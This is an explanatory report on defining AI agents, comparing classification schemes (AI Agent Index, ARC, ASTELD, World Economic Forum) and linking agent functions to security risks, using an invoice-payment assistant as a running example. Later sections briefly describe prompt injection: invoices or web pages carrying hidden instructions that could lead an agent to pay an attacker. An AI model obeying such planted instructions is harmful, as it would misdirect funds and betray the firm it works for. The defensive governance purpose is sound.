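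The OECD distinguishes autonomy from agency, according to PPC Land. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves formulating goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat can therefore have autonomy without agency. This distinction makes sense, but the OECD's description of AI agents seems to include systems without much agency, since they only have to perceive and act with a degree of autonomy to achieve specific goals. Version 3 meets that description, though the firm gave it its goal.

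The term "agentic AI" is harder to apply. In the OECD's summary of its work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, it generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex goals over long periods. The French computing institute Inria (2026) likewise lists orchestrated collaboration between agents among the main features that definitions share. By this standard, version 3 is an AI agent but not agentic AI. It might become agentic AI if the firm split the work between one agent that reads invoices, another that investigates suppliers and a third that coordinates them.

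Many people use the term "agentic AI" more loosely. Weber found that some authors treat it as an umbrella term that includes single agents, while others use it as a synonym for multi-agent systems. Raji and Bashir define it as an autonomous system that perceives a task, adapts to its environment and carries out the task with little or no oversight. A single agent could meet that definition. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use one procurement agent as an example in their May 2026 guidance on agentic AI, so they also seem to include single agents.

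In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) thinks the new vocabulary muddles concepts that already had good names, "intelligent agents" and "multi-agent systems". The complaint is fair, but official documents now use the new label in their titles, so readers can't avoid it. A firm that read only the OECD's definition might decide that guidance on agentic AI didn't apply to version 3, and the procurement example suggests it would be wrong. Checking what a document covers is safer than relying on the term in its title.

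### Checking for six properties

Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz proposed a checklist in November 2025 that is easier to apply than most definitions. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, adopted it for a tool that helps organisations assess their agents. It has six properties:

1. **Goal:** the system pursues a defined objective.
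2. **Perception:** it receives information from its environment.
3. **Action:** it can affect its environment.
4. **Iteration:** it repeats the cycle of perceiving and acting.
5. **Adaptation:** it changes its behaviour in response to feedback.
6. **Termination:** it has a defined condition for stopping.

A system that lacks any of the first three is non-agentic. One that has all three has "minimal agency", and one that has all six is an "agentic system". Version 2 of the invoice assistant is an agentic system. It has the goal of preparing correct payments, perceives messages in the mailbox and acts by drafting transfers. It also repeats this cycle, searches again if a supplier's details don't match and stops when a draft is ready for approval.

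A thermostat counts as having minimal agency because it has a target, a thermometer and a switch. It repeats its cycle until someone turns it off, so it has no stopping condition of its own.

It is strange that the six-property test requires termination. Bent cites a 1999 textbook by Gerhard Weiss in which an agent's interaction with its environment is usually ongoing. Under the test, an assistant that watched a mailbox with no stopping condition would have less agency than one that stopped after each invoice. The first would probably also be more dangerous, because nothing would end a run that had gone wrong. A missing stopping condition is better treated as a fault to fix than as a reason to apply fewer controls.

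Liu and colleagues changed the test by letting their tool leave out properties that don't suit a type of system. Their example is a knowledge assistant, which finds and summarises information but may not act on anything. The tool rates such a system as having minimal agency if it has only a goal and perception. Version 1 could therefore pass if someone entered it as a knowledge assistant, and by the same reasoning so could a spam filter.

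This does little harm in their tool, where the agency label doesn't affect the final risk rating. But a firm that uses the label to decide whether guidance for agents applies should keep action as a requirement, because taking action is the clearest difference between an agent and software that only gives answers.

### The AI Agent Index's criteria

Staufer and colleagues needed to decide which products belonged in their index of agents, so they turned four general properties into checks that a researcher could make from public information.

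| Criterion | General requirement | Practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes consequential decisions with minimal oversight | Does most of the work independently, though people may still make the critical decisions |
| Goal complexity | Breaks a high-level objective into smaller goals | Can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Changes things directly, beyond holding a conversation | Has write access to a computer and can choose its tools |
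| Generality | Handles vague instructions and adapts to new tasks | Can do a range of related tasks rather than one narrow function |

These criteria draw heavily on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales. Environmental interaction roughly takes the place of efficacy, which is a system's power to change its surroundings.

Considering these properties separately is useful because one can increase without the others. A research agent might plan for hours but have permission only to read. A program that deletes old customer accounts has a lot of power, even though its goal is simple. Versions 2 and 3 of the invoice assistant have equally complex goals, but version 3 has more autonomy and more efficacy because it can move money by itself.

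The three-call minimum is arbitrary, though anyone can check whether a system meets it by reading a log. Version 2 meets it by opening a message, checking the supplier and preparing a transfer. A simpler assistant that could only read an invoice and pay it would make two calls and fall short of the minimum, even though the payment is the step that most needs a control.

#### How 95 candidates became 30

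Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidates and found 95. They compared these with other lists of agents and asked two experts on the Chinese market about possible gaps. They documented ambiguous products in full before deciding whether to include them.

Besides meeting the four agency criteria, a product had to meet at least one test of impact: 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and capable of general-purpose tasks. If a company sold ready-made agents and a tool for building similar ones, the two usually shared an entry.

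The index divides the remaining 30 products into chat, browser and enterprise agents. Some of the other 65 may also be agents. Even an excellent agent that a bank built for its own staff would be excluded because the public can't use it, and one from a small company might be excluded because few people had heard of it.

#### Why generality doesn't belong in the test

Generality is both a criterion for agency and a practical requirement in this process. The practical requirement excludes GitHub Copilot, which the index treats as a narrow coding tool, but admits Claude Code because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing code. This suits an index of the agents with the broadest impact, but anyone who used the same criteria to decide what an agent is would be combining two questions, whether a system is an agent and whether it is general-purpose.

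AlphaGo would fail the generality criterion, although it pursues a goal over a whole game. Version 3 would probably fail it too because it handles only invoices, though it may meet the criteria for autonomy, goal complexity and environmental interaction. Despite its narrow purpose, it could still pay a forged invoice. A firm can keep the other three criteria, which are practical and fairly strict, and record generality separately.

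The index also rates the most capable version of a product that a user could readily set up. That's sensible when comparing products, but a firm's own copy may have far fewer permissions.

### Measuring agency by degrees

Bent combines a minimum standard with a scale. To count as an agent at all, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Basic chatbots and simple classifiers fail. Systems that pass get a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions. These are some of Bent's examples:

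| Dimension | Threshold level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A robotic arm that picks parts from set locations | A household robot that cooks and cleans |
| Goal-directed behaviour | An inventory system that adjusts to urgent orders | A teaching system that forms and revises learning objectives |
| Temporal coherence, or consistency over time | A smart home that remembers recent preferences | A research system that draws on failed experiments from months ago |
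| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier that people retrain in batches | A traffic system that learns continuously across a city |
| Autonomy | A trading system that stops when it meets a known error | A factory controller that works out how to recover from a new one |

A robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for interaction and goals. It is at the intermediate level for temporal coherence and autonomy because it keeps a map and returns to its charger unaided. An assistant that manages someone's calendar and travel is at the intermediate level for everything except learning. These ratings are judgements, as Bent acknowledges, but they are more informative than calling both systems agents.

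The minimum standard is somewhat inconsistent about learning. Bent excludes static expert systems, which apply a fixed set of rules, partly because they don't learn. Yet learning isn't one of the three minimum requirements, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent although it can't improve with experience.

*Defining AI Agents*, from September 2026, looks for ways to measure the same five dimensions and collects dozens of existing metrics. One is the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, takes away 1 for misuse and takes away 0.5 for ignoring a better tool. The total is then divided by the number of opportunities to use a tool. Suppose version 3 has ten opportunities, makes the best choice in seven, misuses a tool once and ignores a better one twice. Its score is

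(7 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.5

Another metric, the loop rate, is the share of an agent's steps that return to a state it has already visited. An agent that took 20 steps and visited 15 different states would have a loop rate of 0.25.

Metrics like these could make research on agents much easier to compare, but many of them measure competence rather than agency. If version 3 kept choosing the wrong tool, its dexterity score would fall, but it would still be an agent, and a much more worrying one. Versions 2 and 3 might also get identical scores, since the metric doesn't measure whether a person approves the payment. These metrics are most useful once a firm has decided that its system is an agent and wants to know how well it works.

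### Six systems and three tests

The invoice assistant's three versions are easier to judge next to other common systems. One is a chatbot that can search the web repeatedly before it answers but can't edit or send anything. Another is a script with no language model that opens a folder of invoices every evening, matches their numbers to approved orders and pays any matching invoice of up to 500 euros. The third is a coding tool that reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs tests until they pass.

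| System | Six properties | Index's four agency criteria | Bent's minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant, version 1 | Non-agentic | Fails | Fails |
| Invoice assistant, version 2 | Agentic system | Probably fails on generality | Probably passes |
| Invoice assistant, version 3 | Agentic system | Probably fails on generality | Passes if it keeps track between invoices |
| Chatbot with web search | Non-agentic, unless a search is an action | Fails on write access | Probably fails |
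| Fixed payment script | Minimal agency | Fails on tool choice and generality | Fails on goal-directed behaviour |
| Coding tool | Agentic system | Passes | Passes |

The tests agree on the coding tool, and they agree on version 1 unless a firm uses Liu and colleagues' adjustment. The coding tool could still be left out of the index if it did nothing but code, but that would be because of the index's scope, not because the tool lacked agency.

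Versions 2 and 3 fail the index's test only because they are narrow. If version 3 starts afresh with every invoice, it may also lack the lasting awareness that Bent's standard requires. A strict reader would then exclude it for keeping no record of past payments, which also makes it risky because it could pay the same bill twice.

None of the tests separates version 2 from version 3. Version 2 can pass a test of action because saving a draft payment changes the firm's records, and the index still counts a system as an agent if people make the critical decisions. If a firm recorded only "agent" for both versions, it would lose the most important difference between them, so it also needs to record what each can do without approval.

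Web search is hard to classify because it retrieves information but also sends text out of the organisation. It rarely changes anything, so the chatbot fails the index's requirement for write access. But if an employee pasted a confidential contract into the chat, the model could include part of it in a query. For data protection, it would be sensible to treat the search as an action even if the chatbot doesn't qualify as an agent.

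The tests differ most on the payment script. It has a goal, reads invoices and sends money, so it has minimal agency on the six-property test. It fails the stricter tests because it can't change its plan or choose another tool. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding scripts when they described agentic systems as ones that pursue goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The script's programmer specified everything it does, but it can still pay as much per invoice as version 3 can.

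### Where to set the bar

Requiring only the first three of the six properties is attractive because they cover every system in the table that can change files or move money, and a manager can check them without knowing much about AI. They also cover thermostats, which is a problem only if the organisation has to do something about each one.

The drawback is clearer with Weber's definition. Many chat platforms let employees save a useful prompt as a "custom agent", and research that Weber cites found that relatively few of these connect to outside applications. If each saved prompt is an agent, a firm could have hundreds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity, which would be pointless for a prompt that translates emails. Employees who had filled in the same security form for dozens of harmless prompts might also be less careful when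 version 3 arrived.

A high bar for calling a system an agent reserves the guidance for systems that plan, adapt and choose their tools. Bent quotes Andrew Ng, who puts a model prompted once clearly outside the category and a system that plans and uses tools over many steps clearly inside it, with a grey zone between them. But the damage a system can do depends heavily on its permissions, and a simple system can have dangerous ones. The index's criteria would exclude version 3, and Bent's would exclude the payment script.

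The best compromise for deciding which controls to apply is to check first whether a system has a goal, perceives and acts, and then whether a model chooses the action. Any system that meets the first test needs limits on what it can access and change, even if no one calls it an agent. If it also meets the second, the guidance written for agents should apply. Under these tests, versions 2 and 3 and the coding tool are agents, while the thermostat and the script are not. A chatbot with web search is also an agent if its searches could contain private information.

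The payment script and version 3 should therefore share some controls, such as a 500-euro limit at the bank, which protects the firm from errors in either. But only version 3 needs tests with invoices that contain hidden instructions, because the script can't follow a sentence telling it to pay someone else.

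## Sorting agents by function

Version 3 of the invoice assistant and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, both count as agents, but they need different safeguards because the invoice assistant could pay a criminal and Claude Code could break a program. A firm therefore needs to know what kind of agent it has. The answer depends on which classification it uses, because people have compared agents in very different ways.

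### Five bases for sorting

Russell and Norvig's textbook sorts agents by internal design. A simple reflex agent reacts only to what it senses now, as a thermostat does. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it can't currently sense, as a robot vacuum cleaner does with a map. A goal-based agent works out which actions will achieve a goal, and a utility-based agent also weighs how good each outcome would be, as a route planner might weigh time against tolls. Any of these can also learn.

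These types are useful for teaching people how to build agents, but they are of little use for assessing security. For example, Version 3 and Claude Code are both roughly goal-based, but so is a research agent that can only read.

Finer design details can matter more. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) divides web agents by how they read a page. Some use screenshots, some parse the page's underlying code, and others use the labels that browsers provide for screen readers. An agent that parses the code may take in text that people can't see on the screen, so an employee watching the same page could miss a hidden instruction that misled the agent. This distinction is useful when testing a web agent, but it would be an odd way to organise a firm's whole list of agents.

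In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted AI by its relation to commands. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad objectives in the world. Bostrom uses "tool" to mean software that isn't designed to pursue goals, not the tools that a harness offers a model.

Bostrom was writing about far more powerful systems, but his types fit current products fairly well. Version 1 is an oracle, and Claude Code is usually a genie. Version 3 is more like a very narrow sovereign, because the firm gave it a standing job and nobody tells it to pay each bill. That is a good reason to monitor it between instructions, but the same reason would apply to an agent with a standing job of sorting holiday photos.

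Other lists sort agents by interface, meaning how people use them, or by freedom of action. One scale of freedom, from Feng and colleagues, has five levels named after the user's role:

- **L1, operator:** the user directs every action.
- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and act together.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent leads but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **L4, approver:** the agent involves the user only when a specified risky action needs approval.
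- **L5, observer:** the user can only watch.

Version 3 is at L4 because it asks for approval only for payments above 500 euros. If the firm removed that step, the same software would move to L5. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, likewise treats autonomy and authority as design choices rather than inherent properties of an agent.

For many organisations, function is the most natural way to sort agents, because a manager may not know how an agent's loop works but will know that it pays invoices. However, people use the word "function" for at least three different things.

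### Three meanings of "function"

Function can mean an agent's field of work. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), separately covers conversational, shopping, flight operations, medical, trading and coding assistants, as well as automated scientific discovery. It distinguishes agents that assist people in such fields from agents that interact with each other, for instance in a simulated society.

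Function can also mean the kind of action an agent takes, such as retrieving information, writing a document or making a payment. This can vary within a single field: one trading assistant might summarise company reports, while another places orders. Conversely, a hospital and a law firm might both use agents that only search documents, though the documents contain different kinds of private information.

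The lists of actions vary too. Liu and colleagues' TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC) has three levels of action authority: reading or advising, creating or changing content, and executing full transactions. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to authorise agents, gives reading, writing, executing, communicating and transacting as examples of permissions.

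The Forum's longer list is better for describing what an agent does. Sending an email doesn't fit neatly into ARC's levels, though it can disclose a contract or commit a firm to a price. ARC also ranks its levels in a single order, while real permissions can come in any combination. A payment agent might be able to transfer money but not read the mailbox that the invoice came from.

The third meaning is an agent's role in a team, and Weber describes several. A router matches a request to one of a fixed set of specialist agents. An orchestrator breaks a task into parts and gives them to workers. A planner does this too, but also revises the plan when the executors report back. Guardrail agents check what other agents receive and produce, and can block an action that breaks a rule.

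In Anthropic's Research feature, one of Weber's examples, a lead agent chooses a research strategy and gives parts of the work to subagents, which search in parallel. The lead then combines their findings and decides whether to continue. All of these agents do research, but a mistake by the lead can send every subagent in the wrong direction, while a mistake by one subagent may spoil only its own part.

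Roles also affect permissions. Under the Forum's rules, an agent can't delegate authority that it doesn't have, and an agent that acts on another's request has only the permissions that both share. Suppose the firm splits version 3 into a planner that may authorise payments of up to 500 euros and a payment agent with a limit of 5,000 euros. When the planner calls the payment agent, the limit should still be 500 euros.

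### The current lists

Staufer and colleagues sort the 30 agents in their index by how people mainly interact with them. The autonomy levels below are Feng's.

| Type | Number | What it covers | Typical autonomy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | Chat and command-line interfaces with extensive tools | L1–L3 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus AI |
| Browser | 5 | Agents that operate a browser, phone or computer | L4–L5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, ByteDance Agent TARS |
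| Enterprise | 13 | Business platforms, usually for building automated workflows | L1–L2 during design, L3–L5 once running | Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow Agent |

Enterprise agents have two ranges, one for designing the agent and one for running it. Someone first chooses the agent's triggers, actions and limits, often with AI assistance. The finished agent may then start whenever an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody involved in the individual task.

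Liu and colleagues identified ARC's seven types using four axes: function and field of work, autonomy, operating environment, and authority and reach. The last column shows what mainly distinguishes each type.

| ARC type | Example | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | A deep research agent | Freedom of action |
| Coding assistant | Claude Code or Codex | Field of work |
| Decision support system | A tool that advises physicians | Kind of action |
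| Embedded or physical agent | A Waymo car | Environment |
| Knowledge assistant | An agent that answers questions | Kind of action |
| Tool-using agent | An agent that queries databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools | Technical method |
| Transaction or commerce agent | A trading algorithm | Kind of action |

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), which preceded its guide to authorisation, doesn't put each agent into one category. Larsen sets out its seven dimensions, which together make a profile:

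- **Function:** the task the agent performs
- **Role:** whether it is a specialist or a generalist
- **Predictability:** whether it is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result
- **Autonomy:** how far it can plan, decide and act independently
- **Authority:** its permissions and access to other systems
- **Use case:** the field or workflow in which people use it
- **Environment:** how simple or complex its surroundings are

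The Forum uses "function" for an agent's task and "use case" for the setting of that task. It uses "role" for how broad the agent's work is, not for whether the agent is a planner or a checker.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies platforms for running or building agents along six axes, each with four or five categories. Its name is an acronym of the axes.

| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
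| Architecture | A1: one long-running program; A2: visual workflow; A3: library of parts for developers; A4: graph of steps that can loop and resume; A5: several agents linked by messages |
| Security | S1: no built-in boundary; S2: approval prompts and fixes after problems arise; S3: tool permissions and sandboxes; S4: enterprise controls, such as access by job role and audit logs |
| Tool integration | T1: fixed at setup; T2: plugin marketplace; T3: connections through MCP; T4: large library of ready-made connectors |
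| Execution | E1: one agent in a loop; E2: conversation between agents; E3: graph with branches and saved states; E4: pipeline that starts when an event occurs |
| Level of autonomy | L1: needs an instruction for every action; L2: needs approval for every action; L3: acts within a set scope; L4: completes complex goals from start to finish; L5: runs continuously without oversight |
| Deployment | D1: user's device; D2: user's server; D3: vendor's cloud; D4: inside another application |

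ASTELD's autonomy levels come from a different scale than Feng's, though both run from L1 to L5. Version 3 is L4 on Feng's scale but L3 on ASTELD's, because it acts within the scope the firm set.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, may publish a further list. According to the announcement, its *AI Agents* (2026) will include eleven named agent types, each with a security profile, and six independent axes, but the types and axes aren't named yet. Peer review closed in July 2026, and the Alliance tells readers to wait for the final version. A list with a security profile for each type would be more directly useful than most existing lists, provided the types don't overlap too much.

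### How well the lists work

In a good list, every agent would fit exactly one category, all the categories would be based on the same property, and knowing an agent's category would help someone choose controls for it. None of the four published lists fully meets these criteria.

| List | Do the categories exclude one another? | Do they cover every agent? | Do they keep to one basis? | Do they predict controls? |
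|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | Mostly | No | Mostly | Partly |
| ARC | No | Nearly | No | Mainly for coding assistants |
| World Economic Forum | Not the aim, since every agent gets a full profile | Yes | Yes, within each dimension | Yes, but mostly through authority, autonomy and environment |
| ASTELD | Usually, within each axis | No, only platforms for agents built on language models | Yes, within each axis | Partly |

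#### Overlapping categories

Most of the overlaps in ARC come from its "tool-using" and "autonomous" types. Nearly every useful agent built on a language model calls tools. Liu and colleagues' example of a tool-using agent queries a database, so it could also be a knowledge assistant. Their example of an autonomous agent does deep research, which also involves retrieving and synthesising information. A Waymo car is both physical and autonomous, and a trading algorithm may be autonomous and transactional.

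The four axes behind ARC are sensible, but the final list mixes types from different axes. Giving each agent a position on all four would be fairer. The Waymo car would then have separate entries for its environment and autonomy, and nobody would have to decide which was more important.

Hyacinth Nwana's 1996 paper *Software Agents: An Overview* had a similar problem because it sorted agents by several criteria at once. Its types were collaborative, interface, mobile, information, reactive, hybrid and smart agents. "Mobile" described programs that moved from one computer to another, "reactive" described internal design, and "information" described the work, so an agent that travelled between computers to collect information belonged to two types. Nwana acknowledged that information agents were named for what they did, and collaborative and interface agents for what they were.

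The AI Agent Index (2025) is tidier, but its boundaries aren't always clear. Its website labels Browser Use's agent, which operates websites, as "Enterprise", while Staufer and colleagues count it as a browser agent when they discuss autonomy. ChatGPT Agent also operates websites through a virtual browser, but the Index classes it as a chat agent because people control it from a chat window.

Disagreements can also arise because people classify different parts of a product. Kang and colleagues divide agents into web, computer-use, coding and research agents, and place AutoGen among the web agents. Li and colleagues describe AutoGen as a platform for collaboration between several agents. Both are right, because AutoGen includes a component that browses the web. But the "web agent" label could mislead a firm that uses AutoGen for something else.

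Weber avoids this dispute by letting categories overlap. The survey describes seven forms of application: chats, custom agents, two kinds of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), workflows with AI steps, copilots and coding agents. RAG finds relevant passages in a document collection and adds them to the prompt. Ordinary software searches the collection in the simpler kind, while the model selects what to retrieve in "agentic RAG". When one form contains another, Weber recommends classifying the part the user interacts with and recording the inner parts as properties.

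#### Agents with no category

Staufer and colleagues say that their three types suit the products in the Index and are not exhaustive. A delivery robot, for example, does not clearly fit any of them, but it would fit easily into ARC, which also covers vehicles and industrial equipment.

ARC gets some of this breadth from "autonomous" and "tool-using", the same two types that cause its overlaps. Without them, the remaining categories would be more distinct, but some agents, such as one that posts on social media, would have no clear place. An "other" category would include these agents but give no guidance on which controls they need.

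None of Weber's forms fits version 3 well. It resembles a workflow with AI steps because it runs when an email arrives and has a checkpoint for large payments. But workflows follow a sequence set in advance, while version 3 decides what to look up next. Its loop is more like a coding agent's, though it doesn't write code. Version 3 also doesn't fit naturally into any of Kang and colleagues' four groups, unless the firm has it operate the bank's website through a browser.

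None of ASTELD's six axes describes what an agent is for. A firm could use n8n, one of the platforms that Li and colleagues classify, to build one agent that answers questions about holiday leave and another that pays suppliers, and both could have the same ASTELD profile. Li and colleagues do notice three rough functional groups in their results (personal assistants, systems for coordinating several agents, and workflow automation), but these groups are not part of the classification.

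#### Whether a category predicts controls

An agent's interface gives some indication of its protections. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands, while several browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Makers of consumer agents generally build in protections, but makers of agent-building platforms often leave customers to configure them. A firm that buys an enterprise platform should therefore check which protections it has to switch on itself.

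These findings describe what vendors do, which may not be what an agent needs. They also don't show how much agents of the same type differ. Chat agents typically operate at L1 to L3, but ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4, and a chat product's deep research mode can reach L5. A question typed into the same window may produce either a paragraph of text or a series of actions on a website.

An agent's interface is also weak evidence of its function. Companies advertise research and information synthesis for 12 of the 30 agents, including chat assistants and enterprise platforms. They advertise operating websites and other graphical interfaces for seven, including browser agents and some chat products.

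Weber's forms are better at showing when a person can catch a mistake. A copilot's user sees the result of each action and can correct it, while a coding agent's user sees only the final result. Weber found that vendors' switch from "copilot" to "agent" often coincided with this change in what the user sees. Still, an agent's approval settings can give the user an earlier chance to step in.

In ARC, the type matters most for coding assistants. Liu and colleagues give them an extra assessment because they produce executable code, have direct access to computers and are part of the supply chain for other software. Most other types share the same core questions, and the final risk rating comes from a separate scoring system. But Claude Code is also a tool-using agent, so an employee could choose that type in good faith and miss the questions for coding assistants.

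The Forum's profile leads more directly to controls. Larsen recommends more safeguards for agents with high authority and autonomy in complex environments, and stricter monitoring for agents whose behaviour isn't deterministic. Agents that interact with outside systems should operate under "zero trust", meaning that each connection has to be verified as legitimate. In Larsen's example, a robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy but low authority, so it needs much less scrutiny than a personal assistant that can reach sensitive data on several platforms.

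None of Larsen's three recommendations depends on the agent's field of work. Functional categories are still useful, because permissions help determine how much damage a mistake could do but aren't enough for a firm to choose the right test and reviewer. For example, two agents may both have permission to edit files on one computer. If one edits software, somebody should run the program and look for security flaws. If the other edits patient leaflets, somebody with medical knowledge should check the advice.

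ASTELD's security axis records the controls that a platform already has. A rating of S4 means that audit logs and access controls are available, but an agent on the platform may not need them, and the buyer may not have set them up properly. Autonomy ratings can also differ from how people use an agent. The designers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people control through messaging apps, intended users to approve each action, which is L2, but many users choose "allow always" and effectively run it at L4.

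### Two agents in every list

The table shows where version 3 and Claude Code fit. Version 3's ASTELD profile is based on the assumptions that the firm runs it on its own server with a fixed set of tools and that the harness enforces the payment limit. Li and colleagues did not classify Claude Code, so its profile is an estimate.

| List | Invoice assistant, version 3 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
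| Russell and Norvig | Goal-based | Goal-based |
| Bostrom | Narrow sovereign | Genie |
| AI Agent Index | Enterprise | Chat |
| ARC | Transaction, tool-using and autonomous | Coding and tool-using, and autonomous in some modes |
| World Economic Forum | A specialist that processes and pays invoices; not deterministic; high autonomy within limits; can read, write and transact; works with a mailbox open to strangers | A broad agent that writes and runs code; not deterministic; autonomy depends on settings; can read, write and execute; works in a programmer's files |
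| ASTELD | A1, S3, T1, E1, L3, D2 | A1, S3, T3, E1, L2–L4, D1 |
| Weber | Between a workflow and a coding agent | Coding agent |
| Kang and colleagues | No clear category | Coding agent |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Types not yet public | Types not yet public |

People control Claude Code by typing messages, and it can do many things besides programming, so its place under "chat" in the Index is less strange than it looks beside ARC's "coding assistant". The firm could connect it to the mailbox and the bank and ask it to process invoices. Claude Code would then have the same function as version 3 and need many of the same controls.

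For this reason, the Forum's 2026 guide calls for one authorisation profile per deployment. A firm that uses Claude Code for both programming and invoices would have two profiles. If several agents work together, the Forum treats their deployment as one system but still records each agent's role, tools and memory.

Claude Code's estimated profile also raises a question about Li and colleagues' suggestion in ASTELD that platforms on users' own devices tend to have weaker security than platforms on servers. OpenClaw is the only local platform among their eight, so adding one more with tool permissions and a sandbox could change that pattern.

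### Several tags or one label

The overlaps are a good reason to give each agent several tags. A firm could record each agent's field of work, the actions it can take with and without approval, and its role in any team. The following example assumes that Claude Code is in a mode that asks before it edits files or runs commands.

| Tag | Version 2 | Version 3 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work | Supplier payments | Supplier payments | Software development |
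| Actions without approval | Read, write drafts | Read, write drafts, pay up to 500 euros | Read |
| Actions with approval | Pay any amount | Pay more than 500 euros | Write, execute |
| Role | Works alone | Works alone | Leads subagents |

A single label such as "finance agent" would hide the difference between versions 2 and 3, which the tags show. The tags would also show what changed if somebody switched Claude Code to a mode that edits files freely.

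Tags also make it easier to classify new kinds of agent. If the firm builds an agent that checks version 3's payments, it can add "checker" to the list of roles without reorganising the classification. ARC has no obvious type for an agent whose main job is to supervise another agent's work.

The cost is extra work and more opportunities to disagree. Suppose two reviewers each classify an agent on six tags, and for any one tag they have a 90% chance of agreeing. If these chances are independent, the probability that they agree on the entire profile is

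0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so they would produce different profiles nearly half the time. The disagreement might concern something minor, but someone would have to check. A single label also requires judgement, though there is only one answer to argue about.

More tags don't necessarily provide more information either. ASTELD's categories allow 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 6,400 profiles, ignoring ranges. Li and colleagues classified eight platforms with ASTELD and found that each had a different profile, but this isn't surprising with so many possible combinations. Architecture and tool integration alone would have distinguished all eight. Li and colleagues also found that architecture and execution usually go together, so knowing one is often enough to predict the other.

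A firm can limit the work by keeping only tags that could change a control, a test or the person responsible. "Can make payments" belongs in the security register because it may call for a limit at the bank. "Uses a visual workflow" probably doesn't, though it may matter to the engineers who maintain the agent. The Forum similarly lets organisations record less detail for an experiment than for an agent that an important business process depends on.

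Single labels are still convenient for conversation and for counting agents. Most people would rather hear that the firm has four coding agents and two finance agents than listen to six profiles. The firm can keep those labels as long as it uses the tags to choose controls, including when it decides whether version 3, its "finance agent", may pay a bill.

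## What each function puts at risk

If the firm calls version 3 a "finance agent", its managers will probably think first of lost money. The label "research agent" would make them think of wrong answers or leaked documents. Starting a risk review from these labels is sensible if agents with the same job tend to fail in the same ways.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies group the security risks of agents into five categories:

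- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its access.
- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets up the agent insecurely or connects it to something unsafe.
- **Behaviour:** the agent does something its owners didn't intend, either by itself or because someone manipulated it.
- **Structural:** faults spread through the links between agents, tools and outside services.
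- **Accountability:** nobody can tell which component or decision caused an outcome.

The agencies illustrate each category with an agent in a particular job, but they don't rank the categories for each function. The last column of the table is a judgement that draws on their scenarios.

| Function | Access the job requires | What can be lost | Main category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and retrieval | Web pages and document collections | Confidential information, reliable answers | Accountability |
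| Coding | Source code and a command line | Working software, passwords, the security of everyone who installs the program | Behaviour |
| Browser and computer use | Whatever the user can reach when logged in | Accounts, private messages, other people's bookings | Behaviour |
| Business workflow and customer service | Customer records, email and internal systems | Customer data, refunds, continuity of service | Design and configuration |
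| Payment and trading | A bank or trading account | Money | Privilege |
| Physical operation | Sensors and motors | Lives, health, property | Behaviour |
| Coordinating other agents | Authority to assign work | Anything the other agents can reach | Structural |

### Research and retrieval

A research agent needs to read widely but rarely needs to change anything. Its typical failure is a plausible answer that its sources don't support. The agencies discuss this under accountability, because an agent with the right documents may still answer from what its model learned in training, and the reader often can't tell from the answer which it used. An employee could confirm that every reference in a report is real and still miss a figure that came from none of them.

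An agent with read-only access can also do harm if it can read too much. In one of the agencies' examples, a calendar assistant can see every meeting in an organisation, though it needs to see only its user's meetings. It might tell a junior employee about a merger that the directors are still discussing.

Outside material also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 did well against attacks sent directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. This matters for research agents because they spend most of their time on outside content.

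### Coding

A coding agent has to read and edit source code and run commands, and it may find passwords that programmers have left in their files. Its typical failure is a program that works but isn't secure. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-relevant tasks had vulnerabilities. That was an early version of Copilot, and current tools are much better at programming. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure, and this finding may be less outdated.

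The coding tools can have flaws too. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in more than ten AI coding products.

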